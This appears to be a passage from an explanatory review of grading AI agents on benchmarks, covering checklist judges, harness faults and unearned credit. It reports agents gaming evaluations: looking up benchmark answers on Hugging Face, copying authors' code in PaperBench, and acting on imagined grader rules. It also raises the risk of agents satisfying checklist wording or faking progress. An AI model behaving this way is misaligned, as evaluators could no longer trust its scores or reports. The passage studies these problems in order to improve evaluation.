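Qin and colleagues first used AUC to measure how well the score separated runs that passed the official test from runs that failed. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. The method's AUC was 0.689, compared with 0.619 for a judge that gave each run a single overall score and 0.613 for a checklist with the same five questions for every task. On runs scored by both methods, its lead over the single overall score was 0.056 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.118), so an improvement is likely, but the result doesn't quite rule out there being no difference.

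The checklist scores also matched human preferences more often than the single overall score did (73.0% of the time versus 61.3%). Five people compared runs of the same task, using 96 runs from 12 tasks. They agreed only moderately with each other about how far each run had got, which limits how well any scoring method could match their judgments.

To test whether the judge relied on the evidence, the researchers took 218 items it had marked yes and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to no for 73.5% of the items and to either no or abstain for 78.1%, so it still accepted more than a fifth of them even though the log no longer supported them.

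Repeated grading with the same judge gave very similar scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced that judge, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.615 with the originals, so results from different judges shouldn't be mixed.

Letting the judge abstain is more honest than making it guess, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A run with one yes and eight abstentions would score 1, so Qin and colleagues also report the share of items the judge could decide. The log often contains too little evidence for a decision. On a set of software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. In 58 of 74 usable pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful run, both runs had the same score.

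The quotation rule keeps out invented requirements but can't ensure the checklist is complete. On 20 new tasks, all 214 items passed the program's checks, but those checks don't test for missing items. Unstated requirements are especially easy to miss. A request for "a sales report", for example, doesn't mention duplicate rows, so an item about them would have nothing to quote.

### Faults in the test itself

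Some errors come from the harness or the test environment, and a better judge would not fix them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes several that its developers found in the original benchmark and in their new setup, which grades each run every 30 minutes:

- **Missing scores:** Three faults in the harness or its configuration prevented some tasks from producing any score.
- **Old results:** Files from one round of grading could remain when the next began.
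- **Leaked answers:** Hidden data used by the grader could become available to the agent when it resumed work.

The developers separated the grader from the agent's running programs and cleared the grading logs before letting the agent continue. They also checked successful runs for access to hidden material and reran the affected tasks. Each extra round of grading during a run adds another chance for hidden data to leak.

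Each task must also have a reference solution that gets full marks on every hidden case. This proves that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but not that it accepts other correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that was also one of those tested, checks whether the instructions give the agent enough information to satisfy the grader.

Other faults can be found only by reading the logs of what the agents did. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs in total, and used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. Many agents had taken shortcuts, such as searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and looking up the answer instead of solving the task. A grader that checks only the final answer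 would mark an answer found this way as correct.

Kapoor and colleagues also found in the logs that one harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had leaked data to the agent, so they had to discard results from runs they had already paid for. Agents in AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, had instructions not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, scored lower partly because they followed these instructions and held back correct answers when the evidence seemed insufficient.

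Leaks and shortcuts raise an agent's score, while broken graders and misleading instructions lower it. These faults can also distort comparisons between models, because some agents are more likely to find a leak or take an instruction literally.

PaperBench checks for one such shortcut, copying the original authors' code. A program searches the logs for banned web addresses, and a person reviews any matches. Starace and colleagues found violations in ten of 646 runs and scored those runs zero. The true number may be higher, because the search can't catch a copy hosted at an address that isn't on the banned list.

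### Do many small checks make credit too easy?

Dividing a task into many checks gives an agent more ways to earn credit without producing anything useful. In PaperBench, agents got most of their credit for code that appeared correct, and almost none for matching the papers' results. An agent that wrote plausible code for every requirement and never ran it could still earn a substantial score. But the human experts showed the same pattern, so the gap is partly because results are harder to match. Correct code is also progress towards a replication.

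Agents can work differently when they know or guess what the checks are. In a development run of Bank-World, Gemini considered paying a customer $204 in one credit, but decided that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and made two payments instead. Both approaches were valid and the change did no harm, but the agent had acted on a grading rule it had imagined. Qin and colleagues warn that the risk is greater in training, where a model could learn to satisfy the wording of many small checklist items instead of doing the work.

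Four runs in which the agent did nothing substantial all scored zero on the Grounded Checklist, which suggests that detailed checks can avoid rewarding empty work. Qin and colleagues also compared a successful and an unsuccessful run of each command-line task. The successful run scored higher in 40 of the 69 usable pairs and lower in only two, but the runs tied in the other 27.

Mandatory requirements also limit unearned credit. Rupawalla calculated what an agent that did nothing would score in Bank-World. On 45 of the 50 tasks, a mandatory requirement would reduce its score to zero. On the other five, the formula would allow partial credit, with maximum scores from 0.67 to 0.90. The agent would reach those maximums only if the judge passed every remaining criterion, which is unlikely when the agent has done no work.

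A designer can also use fewer, larger checks. Starace and colleagues tried merging everything below the third level of a PaperBench rubric, so that the judge gave each merged part a score between 0 and 1. On one submission, this cut the cost of grading to a tenth and made the score only slightly less accurate, but it worked poorly in some other cases. They expect larger checks to become more practical as judges improve.

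Tests with idle agents are only a minimum safeguard, because an agent that does nothing isn't trying to earn credit. In a harder test, evaluators would tell an agent to get the highest score it can with as little useful work as possible, then have people grade the result. Starace and colleagues say they can't yet rule out loopholes in PaperBench, and they propose studying whether agents can convincingly appear to have done better than they did.
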